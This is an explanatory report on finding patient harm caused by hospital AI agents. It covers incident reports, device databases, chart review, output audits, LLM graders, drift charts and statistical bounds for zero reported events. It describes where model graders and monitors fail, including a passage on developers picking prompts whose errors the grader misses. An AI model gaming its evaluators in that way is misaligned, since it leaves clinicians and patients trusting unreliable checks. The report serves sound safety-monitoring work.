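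| Did staffing or design contribute? | The draft didn't show the earlier drug list, but a pharmacist was there to check | The draft didn't show the list, and nobody else checked |

The saved draft shows whether the agent or the physician removed the drug, but the reviewer should also read the notes the agent worked from. If none of them mentioned restarting the drug, the agent accurately summarised incomplete notes. The fault would then lie partly with whoever wrote the notes and partly with a design that gave the agent the notes but not the drug list.

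For the clot, the reviewer can only estimate whether the agent made the difference. If the patient would have taken the drug as prescribed, a rough calculation is:

chance that the agent caused the clot = chance that a physician alone would have listed the drug × share of such clots that the drug prevents

Suppose physicians writing alone would list the drug 90% of the time, and the drug prevents two-thirds of these clots. The chance that the agent caused this clot is then 60%. If physicians often forget paused drugs and would list this one only 60% of the time, the chance falls to 40%. These figures are invented, but the estimate depends on how often a hospital's physicians left out such drugs before it had an agent, so the hospital needs to know that rate. Without it, a reviewer can honestly write little more than "the agent contributed".

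The physician could have caught the omission, but most physicians in her position might have missed it too. Ratwani describes simulations in which physicians replied to patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, and 75% of them missed an error in a draft. Checking a discharge summary is a different task, and the share could be higher or lower. But if even half of physicians would miss such an omission, retraining the one who did would do little to protect future patients.

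In Mui and colleagues' scheme, the two versions differ only in their effect on care. Both have the same trigger, a paused drug, and the same mechanism, its omission from the draft. The best corrective action is also the same, such as a program that compares the summary with the earlier drug list and stops the physician from signing until they have explained any missing blood thinner. A hospital that investigates only the stroke will therefore learn about the fault later than it could have, after a patient has been harmed.

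In practice, incident reporting could miss both cases. The pharmacist fixed the problem with a phone call and may see no reason to file a report. The patient with the stroke may go to another hospital, where the staff see a signed summary with no blood thinner on it and assume a doctor stopped the drug on purpose.

### When an agent fails to escalate

When an agent fails to alert a nurse, there may be no faulty document to find, whereas a reviewer can check a faulty summary against a drug list. In the earlier example, a chemotherapy patient mentions a fever during a call about an appointment. The voice agent moves the appointment, and the next night the patient arrives in the emergency department with a severe infection. The hospital's log shows that the call ended with the patient's request met. No staff member heard the call, so nobody will report the missed alert unless someone in the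 emergency department asks whether the patient had phoned.

Staff can fail to notice that alerts have stopped, even across a whole hospital. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), Pennsylvania's patient safety agency, describes a nurse who noticed one night that her pager wasn't receiving alarms for a patient with an abnormal heart rhythm. She tested the other pagers on her unit and found that none of them worked. The failure affected the entire hospital, but no other unit had reported it because none had noticed. No AI was involved, but staff would find it at least as hard to notice that an AI agent had stopped escalating calls.

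Reviewers can judge whether the agent departed from what the hospital intended only if the hospital wrote down its intentions precisely. They can check a transcript against a rule that the agent must transfer every chemotherapy patient who mentions a fever, but not against an instruction to "escalate when appropriate." If the rule named a temperature and the patient's was just below it, the agent did what the hospital told it to, and the hospital needs to change the rule.

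The reviewer should also replay the call several times, just as testers should repeat tasks before go-live. If the agent transfers the patient in 18 of 20 replays, it made an occasional error that a second check might catch. If it never transfers the patient, it probably misjudges something about the call consistently. Mui and colleagues give the example of a bystander whose reassurance leads an AI tool to underrate an emergency. Replaying the call with and without a remark such as "my husband says it's nothing" would show whether this had happened.

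It is much harder to say what would have happened if the agent had alerted a nurse. That depends on how soon the nurse would have phoned back, what she would have advised, and whether the patient would have followed the advice. If nurses were taking 12 hours to return calls and the patient became critically ill after eight, an alert would have changed nothing. The reviewers also know the outcome, which makes the fever look more ominous than it did at the time. To correct for this, they can mix the transcript with those of 20 ordinary calls and give them all to triage nurses who don't know the outcomes. If most of the nurses would have escalated this call, the agent fell short of ordinary practice.

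Some failures can't be detected from a single case. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that reports an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The device may be working correctly, since an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of health. But if it reported 80% for each of 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, something would be wrong with it. Similarly, a hospital that sets its agent to escalate only calls above a certain level of risk has accepted that a few urgent calls will fall below it. To find out whether the agent misses more than that, the hospital has to look at many calls together.

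A clear result for the group would not show whether the agent had harmed a particular patient, either. In the earlier heart failure example, 220 of 1,000 patients with an agent returned to hospital, compared with 200 of 1,000 without one. Even if the agent caused all 20 extra readmissions and prevented none, it would be responsible for only one in 11 of the 220, and nobody could tell which ones.

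### AI in the American device database

MAUDE, run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is the largest public collection of American reports on medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to it. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered devices cleared up to July 2023 and found 489 reports. A Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025.

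| Analysis | Reports | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | 943 | 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries, 2 deaths |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 489 | 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries, 1 death |
| Reuters | 1,401 | At least 115 mention software, algorithms or programming |

The first two analyses cover much the same years, but one found nearly twice as many reports as the other, most likely because they matched devices to reports differently. That is a reason not to rely heavily on either total.

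The labels are also an unreliable way to count the harm done by AI. Both of the deaths that Babic and colleagues found involved users of a blood glucose monitor, but neither report linked the death to the device. One injury followed a false negative from a heart scan analysis, which the company later traced to a human analyst's mistake. Many of the glucose monitor's reported malfunctions were user errors, such as using an expired test strip.

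Two reports about a remote patient-monitoring platform look minor but may matter more. In both cases, emergency alerts failed to reach the right people. Neither patient came to serious harm, so the database lists the reports as malfunctions, the same category as the expired strips. MAUDE doesn't record how often a device is used, so two reports could mean two failures in a million alerts or two in a hundred.

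Many of the reports are impossible to judge because information is missing. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, so an investigator couldn't reliably tell which version of the software was involved in those events. Babic and colleagues say that 73% didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional, though their counts come to 65%. The figure for other devices was 43%. Babic and colleagues don't estimate how many reports are too vague to classify. Reuters found a software problem in only about 8% of the reports it examined, but the other 92% must include both faults unrelated to AI and reports with too little detail to tell.

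A large number of incident reports can prove little about whether software caused harm. One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which surgeons use to track their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi during the device's first three years or so on the market. The manufacturer then added AI, and over roughly the next four years the FDA received at least 100 reports, about nine times as many a year, covering at least 10 injuries. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. The device's current owner says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

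The reports can't establish the cause, as the owner says, but a ninefold increase needs some explanation. Surgeons may have used the device far more often, hospitals may have become readier to report, or the device may have become more dangerous. The number of operations in each period would help distinguish these explanations, but Reuters doesn't give it. Investigators would also need to know what the screen showed the surgeon during the operations in which patients were hurt.

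MAUDE is a poor place to look for reports on most hospital agents. Joyce and colleagues note that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, so an agent that drafts discharge summaries could make serious errors for years without appearing in the database.

### Hospital and national reporting systems

Reports that hospitals file with state and national bodies should include such agents, but few mention AI. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched Pennsylvania's statewide reporting system for reports involving AI. In most of the limited sample, the AI had helped, for example by spotting something on a scan that a human reader had missed. Other reports described software that predicted a patient was about to leave their bed and alerted staff, who still arrived too late to prevent a fall.

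Taylor found very few reports in which AI had caused or contributed to an event. In some, it had misread an image. In another, a new AI program on a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff were reportedly slow to notice an urgent finding. Those notifications could all have been accurate, so a reviewer who checked only whether the output was correct would have cleared the software.

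The small number is weak evidence that AI is safe. The Patient Safety Authority cautions that its analysts may not recognise an AI event unless the reporter writes "AI" or the name of the product, and that reporters may not know AI was involved. The nurse's report of a missing anti-seizure drug, for example, would have mentioned neither AI nor the product. The Authority asks reporters to include both, along with the full context.

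British figures are just as sparse. HSJ reported that the regulator had received five Yellow Card reports on AI voice tools in the 12 months to the start of May 2026. They concerned wrong information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent. General practices in England already use the tools widely, and experts told HSJ they would have expected more reports. They blamed the low number on staff who don't know about the scheme or are too busy to use it. The Yellow Card website also didn't recognise 20 suppliers, which may explain some of the shortfall.

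England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, is now looking into the same tools in hospitals. In *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, it says there are signs that the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents aren't mature enough to give confidence that new risks are being identified. It plans to examine how the tools have harmed or could harm patients, and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

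## Chart review, output audits and automated monitoring

Because incident reports miss so much, hospitals also search for unreported harm. The established method is to read patients' charts for signs of injury. With AI agents, hospitals can also check samples of the agents' output and watch for changes in how the software behaves.

### Trigger-based chart review

Reading every chart would take too long, so reviewers look first for triggers, which are signs in the record that care may have harmed the patient. One trigger is an order for naloxone, an opioid antidote, because a patient who needed it may have received too much morphine. An abnormal laboratory value or a blood transfusion can also be a trigger, as the *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* notes.

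Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2025), in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients*, describe the usual process, in which a nurse screens charts for triggers and a physician then reads the charts that contain one to decide whether care harmed the patient. The physician's review matters because a trigger alone does not show that care caused harm. For example, a patient who needed naloxone may have taken the opioid at home.

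The most common set of triggers is the Global Trigger Tool, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement in the US. In the 10 or so studies that measured its accuracy, it flagged an average of 86.6% of patients with an adverse event and did not flag 68.2% of those without one. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) found an adverse event in 23.6% of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals, according to Agarwala's summary. If 24 of every 100 patients had an adverse event, the nurse would pass on about 45 charts, the physician would confirm an event in about 21 of them, and about three patients' events would be missed.

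A hospital could add triggers that suit its agents. One might be an emergency admission for infection within three days of a call with a voice agent, or a return to hospital within a week for a patient whose discharge summary was drafted by an agent. The reviewer would need the agent's trace as well as the chart, because the chart may show the injury but not what the agent did. If the agent also writes parts of the chart, its omissions could hide the event the reviewer is looking for.

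### How much voluntary reports miss

Researchers can also compare voluntary reports with the results of trigger-based review. Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, in *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting*, combined 14 studies in which reviewers had found 7,166 adverse events in 22,589 records. Across the studies, staff had reported an average of 7.0% of the events (median 3.9%), and the share was below 10% in 12 of the 14. The highest figure, 37.4%, came from a study of psychiatric inpatients, without which the average falls to about 4.7%.

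These percentages may be a little too low, because chart review misses some events that staff do report. Three of the studies counted such events, which makes it possible to work out what share of all known events staff reported:

| Patients | Found by chart review | Found by both | Only reported by staff | Reported share of all known events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in intensive care | 98 | 2 | 2 | 4% |
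| General inpatients | 65 | 9 | 2 | 16% |
| Cancer inpatients | 79 | 2 | 19 | 21% |

Among the cancer patients, staff reported 2.5% of the events that chart review found, but 21% of all events found by either method. Even 21% is probably too high, because the total excludes events that both methods missed.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has studied the same problem in patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Its earlier report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that incident reports captured 14% of harm events. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025) similarly reports that hospitals miss over 85% of harm on average.

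In 2025 the inspector general published a study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Its reviewers had found 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. They asked the hospitals whether their own systems contained these events, and the hospitals answered about 266. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the hospitals had captured 94 of these, or 35%, and missed 49%. The answer was unclear for the other 16%, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%.

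The new study counted events found through record reviews and automatic patient monitoring as well as incident reports, so its higher figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 14%. Record review flagged 54% of the captured events and monitoring flagged 40%. Both methods may have flagged some of the same events, so the share from voluntary reports is uncertain, but it was probably far below 35%.

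Hospitals were no better at capturing severe events than events that caused temporary harm. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and couldn't distinguish the harm in another 20% from the patient's illness. Hospitals often didn't act on the events they captured. Of the 48 captured events with enough information to tell, they investigated 17 and made changes after 11.

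Together, these studies suggest that voluntary reports capture between 4% and 20% of adverse events, and probably less than 10% on most wards. None of the studies measured events involving AI agents. Voluntary reports could well capture a smaller share of those, because staff often don't know that an agent was involved. The range also excludes near misses, since chart reviewers count only harm.

### An LLM that searches charts for errors

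LLMs may make chart review much faster. In *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events*, Trujillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE-AI on 300 ambulance charts of children whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. The software looks for errors in giving epinephrine, a drug that helps restart the heart. The LLM only extracts facts from the chart, such as the child's weight, the dose and the time. Ordinary code, which clinicians checked in advance, then applies rules to those facts. A child weighing 20 kilograms should get 0.2 milligrams, so the code would classify a dose of 2 milligrams as a severe overdose.

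For the reference standard, two specialist physicians read each chart independently and settled any disagreement by consensus. The main results were:

| | SAFE-AI | The same task with an LLM alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overdoses found | 79% | 90% |
| Overdose flags that were false | 15% | 28% |
| Delays found | 98% | 98% |
| Delay flags that were false | 31% | 34% |

SAFE-AI raised fewer false alarms, but the LLM alone found more of the overdoses. A hospital where physicians check every flag might prefer the LLM alone, because physicians can dismiss false alarms but won't be alerted to overdoses the system misses.

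The paper's figures also conflict. Its abstract gives an accuracy of 97.9% for overdoses, but the detailed results give 85%. According to a statistical comparison in the paper, SAFE-AI was correct on 40 overdose cases that the LLM alone got wrong, and there were no cases of the reverse. Across 300 charts, that would make SAFE-AI 13 percentage points more accurate, but the detailed results show a difference of five points.

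False alarms would also be a worse problem in ordinary use. The detailed results imply that about 43% of the charts contained an overdose by the study's definition. If only 1% did and the software made errors at the same rates, about 7% of its overdose flags would be correct.

SAFE-AI could not identify whether software had contributed to an event. The charts date from 2014 to 2019, before hospitals had LLM agents, and its rules cover only doses and times. Today it could flag a tenfold overdose but could not show whether a paramedic misread a label or an AI tool suggested the wrong dose.

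SAFE-AI is probably best used as the first stage of a two-stage review. It took less than a minute to review a two-page chart, while the specialist reviewers needed more than 10. At Stanford, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) found in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* that an LLM screen for surgical infections caught every infection and cut manual screening by 66%, even though it wrongly flagged about 31% of the patients without one. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* cites a test in which an LLM caught about 95% of true cases but only about 15% of its flags were correct, and recommends using such flags to decide which charts a person should read.

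### Random audits of an agent's work

An output audit looks for errors in the agent's work, whether or not they harmed anyone. Clinicians take a random sample of summaries, messages or calls and compare each with the patient's record. If the agent also takes actions, they check the trace of those actions.

The sample size depends on how common the error is and how precisely the hospital wants to measure it:

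sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected error rate and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. If a hospital expects 5% of summaries to omit a medication change and wants to estimate the rate to within plus or minus two percentage points, it needs about 456 summaries. If two reviewers each spent 10 minutes on every summary, the review would take about 152 hours of staff time. A sample of 50 would take about 17 hours, but the margin of error would grow to about six points.

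Small monthly samples can add up. In *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014), reviewers at a Swedish hospital read 20 random charts a month for four years, 960 in all. A hospital could audit an agent at the same pace, but if the agent were updated partway through the year, combining the months before and after the update would be misleading.

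Reviewers should work separately and without seeing any automated verdict on the output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms. An auditor who knows that software has approved a summary could be misled in the same way.

The hospital should also measure how well the reviewers agree. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

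kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each find errors in 10 of 100 summaries, but only five of those summaries are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100, but they would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44. For trigger-based chart review, the Estonian paper cites an average kappa of 0.65. Agreement on the quality of AI output can be much lower. Three urologists who checked an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations reached only slight to fair agreement on which ones were meaningful, according to Abou Mrad and colleagues.

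*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) found that LLM assistance raised agreement between reviewers from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.82 and roughly halved review time. The reviewers also became more accurate, so they weren't just copying the same mistakes. But in an audit of an LLM agent, LLM assistance could lead reviewers to miss the same errors the agent misses.

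Random samples contain few of the cases in which an error would be most dangerous, so the hospital should take an extra sample of those, such as summaries for patients on blood thinners. It has to analyse the two samples separately. Suppose 5% of summaries are high-risk, and auditors find errors in 6% of a sample of 200 high-risk summaries and 1% of a sample of 200 others. Combining the samples would give an error rate of 3.5%, but the rate across all summaries is 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 1.3%.

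Some reviews are meant to find problems to fix, not to produce a rate. *MATRI* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about maternal health. The team reviewed its live conversations every week for problems such as missed emergencies. They used the findings to improve the system and did not treat them as a measure of safety.

### Using one model to grade another

Clinicians can't read a million notes, so developers and hospitals increasingly use a model grader, an LLM that scores another model's work against written criteria. How well this works depends on the information the grader is given. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct agent runs in MedAgentBench, Stanford's simulated health record, and made 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six LLMs then graded the correct and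 faulty versions separately.

| What the graders saw | Correct runs they wrongly flagged | Extra flags on faulty runs whose final answer looked the same |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | 56% | None |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 44% | 49 percentage points |
| Also the record's responses and the agent's reasoning | 8% | 80 percentage points |

A hospital that gives its grader only the final message is therefore wasting its money. Even with the full trace, most warnings would be false if errors were rare. For example, if 1% of runs contained an error, graders that caught every error but also flagged 8% of the correct runs would be right in only about 11% of their warnings.

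Adding a rule-based checker with access to the full record raised detection of the planted errors to 97%. But the checker had an advantage, because its rules covered many of the kinds of error that Ghafouri planted. All six graders were open-weight models, and the strongest current models may do better.

Graders are particularly weak on omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight grader designs did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. This is a serious gap for discharge summaries, because omissions were the most common fault in MedAgentBrief's drafts. Asking the grader to check each fact in the source against the note helped only partly.

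A grader may also share the agent's errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that models from the same family tend to have similar training data and gaps, so a GPT-based grader may pass an error that GPT models generally fail to detect. If an agent writes that a drug is safe with warfarin because its training data contained that mistake, a grader trained on the same data would probably mark the claim as correct.

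An impartial grader can still lack the knowledge to spot an error. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested whether three leading models gave their own answers higher scores and found no systematic tendency to do so. However, the models disagreed with physicians, and with one another, by amounts that varied from task to task.

Using graders from different model families should help, but perhaps less than it seems. If two graders each miss 20% of errors, 4% of errors get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 20% do when they miss the same ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of advice on children's care in which graders agreed with one another more than with physicians. When asked to pass or fail each answer, the graders passed at least 89% of those that physicians had rated unsafe.

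To find out what a grader misses, clinicians have to read a random sample of the outputs it passed. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 summaries and clinicians confirm 200 errors. They also read a random 300 of the 9,500 it passed and find three more errors. That suggests about 95 missed errors in total, so the grader caught roughly 68% of all errors. Because the sample contained only three errors, the number missed could be anywhere from about 20 to 275.

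Relying on a grader becomes riskier when developers use its scores to improve the agent. A team that tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score may be choosing the prompt whose errors the grader misses most often. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that independent, blinded assessors compare the new version with the old one on cases that nobody used in development.

### Detecting drift

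An agent that passed its tests at go-live can get worse later. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) attributes drift in clinical AI mostly to subtle changes in the input data, such as those caused by new protocols or equipment, and partly to changes in the patients. An LLM agent's performance can also change when a supplier replaces the model or a hospital rewrites its prompts.

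A hospital can detect sudden changes by keeping a fixed set of test cases with known answers and rerunning it after every change to the model or prompt. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends this for model graders, with an alert when results differ from the baseline by more than 5%. The method also suits agents. The hospital should run each case several times, as in tests before go-live, so that it doesn't mistake ordinary variation for drift.

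Fixed cases can't reveal changes in the patients or in how doctors write notes. To detect these changes, the hospital can track how often staff heavily edit or override the agent's work. The MedJUDGE review suggests a formal review when people override a grader more than 15% of the time. A single threshold would be too crude for an agent, because overrides could rise from 3% to 12% without triggering a review.

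A control chart compares each week with the tool's own history instead. The usual limits are:

limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose staff have historically rewritten 10% of an agent's drafts, and the agent produces 200 drafts a week. The three-sigma control limits for the weekly rewrite rate are then 3.6% and 16.4%, and the hospital investigates any week when the rate falls outside them.

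| Week | Drafts rewritten, out of 200 | Rate | Outside the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 9.5% | No |
| 2 | 22 | 11.0% | No |
| 3 | 18 | 9.0% | No |
| 4 | 21 | 10.5% | No |
| 5, after a model update | 28 | 14.0% | No |
| 6 | 34 | 17.0% | Yes |

The chart can be slow to show moderate changes. If the true rate had risen to 14% and stayed there, each week would have less than a one in five chance of crossing the upper limit, so the hospital might wait more than a month for a warning. A CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations from week to week, would usually detect such a change sooner.

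A rate below the lower limit also calls for an audit, because staff may have stopped checking the drafts.

If a model grader supplies the scores, it can drift as well. The hospital can test for this by having the grader rescore old outputs that clinicians have already labelled. Those outputs haven't changed, so any change in their scores must come from the grader. The grader's results can also depend heavily on its instructions. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial AI scribes in which changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

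### What vendors need to disclose

None of this works well if the hospital doesn't know when its software changed. In the example above, a hospital that knew about the update could have rerun its fixed cases the same day instead of waiting for the second week of extra rewriting.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes NoteAssist, a fictional LLM tool that drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans. When something goes wrong, the health system needs to know which version was running during the affected visits, which prompt templates and settings it used, and how these changed over time. The team at Mass General Brigham logs the model and data at each stage for its own irAE-Agent, as Gallifant and colleagues describe. A hospital that buys its agent depends on the vendor for much of this information.

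At a minimum, a vendor should notify the hospital before it changes the model, the prompts, or the tools and data the agent can use. It should explain what will change and which tasks might be affected, early enough for the hospital to run its tests. Each output should carry a version number, and the hospital should be able to return to the previous version. The vendor should also announce changes to any model grader it uses. If it buys the underlying LLM from another company, it needs the same notice from that company.

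Vendors may object that their prompts are trade secrets. A hospital can do without the full text if it gets the date of the change, a version number, a description of what changed and time to test. The vendor's assurance that performance is stable is not a substitute, because not all vendors monitor how their tools perform at each hospital and, according to the 2025 paper on drift, the monitoring that vendors do is incomplete.

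How developers and hospitals should divide this work is still unsettled. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that developers track drift while hospitals check that the tool is safe in their own workflow. That division makes sense only if they share what they find, since hospital staff overriding the tool may be the earliest sign of a fault in the developer's model. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association also assigns physicians, developers and health care organizations separate responsibilities for clinical AI.

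### What each method sees and costs

Monitoring takes money and staff for as long as the agent is in use. Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer said that maintaining clinical AI costs far more than expected, according to Diaz (2026) in *Mayo AI chief*. The methods differ a good deal in how much clinician time they need:

| Method | What it can see | How soon | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Events that staff notice and choose to report, including new and unusual ones | Hours to weeks | Minutes per report, plus any investigation |
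| Trigger-based review | Harm that left a sign in the chart, whatever caused it | Usually weeks or months | At 10 minutes a chart, over three hours a month to screen 20 charts, plus the physician's reading |
| Output audit | Errors in the agent's work, including those that did no harm | Days to weeks | About 17 hours for two reviewers to read 50 summaries |
| Model grader | Errors it can recognise in every output, but few omissions | Minutes | Labelling test cases, checking warnings and reading a sample of what it passed |
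| Fixed test cases | Changes in the software on known tasks | The same day | Several hours to set up, then little |
| Edit and override rates | Changes in the agent's work or in how staff treat it | Weeks | Almost none until a warning |

Suppose an update makes a discharge agent omit paused blood thinners from its drafts. Fixed test cases would find the fault on the first day, but only if one included a paused blood thinner. An audit with extra high-risk cases would probably find it within weeks. Override rates would hardly change, because few patients have a paused blood thinner and physicians who missed the omission would accept the draft. Chart review might find nothing until a patient came back with a clot, and it would miss the clot if the patient went to another hospital.

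## What zero reported events can and cannot show

When none of these methods finds anything, a hospital may announce that its agent has caused no reported patient safety events since launch. The statement can be true even if the agent has done a good deal of harm. How reassuring it is depends mainly on how often the agent has run and how many events anyone would have noticed.

Suppose an agent that drafts discharge summaries completes 2,000 runs in its first 30 days, and nobody reports an adverse event. Each run is one exposure. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate is very unlikely to be zero, since agents and physicians both leave things out. The hospital can still calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

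### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a run leads to an adverse event. The chance that a run passes without one is 1 − p, and if the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them do is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

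For 2,000 runs, the bound is about 0.15%, or 1 in 670. A quick approximation is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The rule is accurate enough even for small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues note in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

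As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that if the agent's rate were above 1 in 670, a record with no events would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1 in 670. The rule of three gives a one-sided bound, but statistical software often prints a two-sided 95% interval, whose upper end is about 3.7/n. Two analysts can therefore report different bounds for the same data without either making a mistake.

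Some agents work continuously, for example by watching a queue, and have no obvious unit to count. The hospital can then use a rate over time. If events occur at a constant average rate of λ a day, the chance of none in T days is e^(−λT), and the upper bound is:

λ = 3 ÷ T

For 30 days, that is 0.1 events a day, or about three a month. This agrees with the other calculation, because 0.15% of 2,000 runs is also three. But a daily rate applies only while use stays the same. If the hospital doubles the number of runs, events will probably double too.

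A month with no adverse events is not unusual, even for an agent that does some harm. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the agent would cause two adverse events a month on average, but about 14% of months would have none. If 100 hospitals ran such an agent, about 14 could truthfully report no events in their first month, and those 14 would probably be the most eager to publicise their results.

### When most events go unreported

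All of this assumes that someone records every event. If staff record only a share c of them, the chance that a run produces a report is c × p, and the bound becomes:

upper bound = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) ÷ c, or about 3 ÷ (n × c)

If only 10% of adverse events are reported, the upper bound for the 2,000 runs rises from 0.15% to about 1.5%, so the agent could be causing as many as 30 adverse events a month instead of three. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the agent would harm about two patients a month, but the hospital would receive no reports in 82% of months. A month without reports therefore does little to distinguish that rate from zero.

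Low capture also makes it much slower to rule out rare events. At 2,000 runs a month, the hospital would need:

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed, full capture | Clean runs needed, 10% capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 (5 days) | About 3,000 (6 weeks) |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 (6 weeks) | About 30,000 (15 months) |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 (15 months) | About 300,000 (over 12 years) |

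No hospital will run the same version of an agent for 12 years, so voluntary reports can't establish a rate as low as 1 in 10,000 at this volume. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, which leaves each hospital to decide how low a bound it needs.

The capture rate is uncertain. If voluntary reports capture between 4% and 20% of adverse events, as the chart-review studies suggest, the upper bound for 2,000 runs with no reported events lies between 0.75% and 3.7%. A hospital should report that range instead of picking a convenient value.

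Researchers in other fields routinely make this correction. *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, an English coronavirus survey, assumed that its swab test would detect 65% of infections. It calculated that 476 negative tests in an area would rule out a prevalence above 1.2%. The rule of three with the same correction gives 1.0%, so the survey seems to have used the stricter two-sided limit.

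Biologists who count birds and bats killed by wind turbines have a problem similar to the hospital's, because they often find no carcasses. *Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed* (Huso, Dalthorp and Dail, 2015) describes experiments that measure the chance of finding one. A carcass may land where nobody searches, a scavenger may take it, or a searcher may walk past it. Adverse events can be missed in similar ways. Nobody may review the call, a colleague may treat the harm without writing anything down, or a reviewer may blame the patient's illness. If half of events occur where someone is looking, half of those are recorded, and reviewers recognise 40% of the recorded ones, the capture rate is 10%.

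An average capture rate can hide a type of event that staff never report. Staff might report half of the medication errors they see but none of the urgent calls that an agent failed to pass on, because they never hear about those calls. For the missed calls, c is zero and the formula gives no bound, however many runs pass without a reported event. The hospital would have to review a sample of the calls instead.

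Drug regulators are wary of voluntary reports for similar reasons. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes guidance that advises companies not to use the rate of such reports to state how common a side effect is. If a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale, the guidance favours applying the rule of three to the patients studied in trials. This can overstate how common some side effects are, but it at least uses patients who were being examined for harm.

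### Why 2,000 runs may count as fewer

The formula also treats the 2,000 runs as independent trials of one unchanging system on typical patients. In practice, several runs may concern the same patient. If an agent rewrites a patient's draft every night from mostly the same notes, five clean drafts are not five separate pieces of evidence. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a standard correction, known as the design effect, for animals that live on the same farm:

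design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of runs per patient, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five runs for each of 400 patients and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 2,000 runs then provide as much information as about 667 independent runs, and the bound triples to 0.45%.

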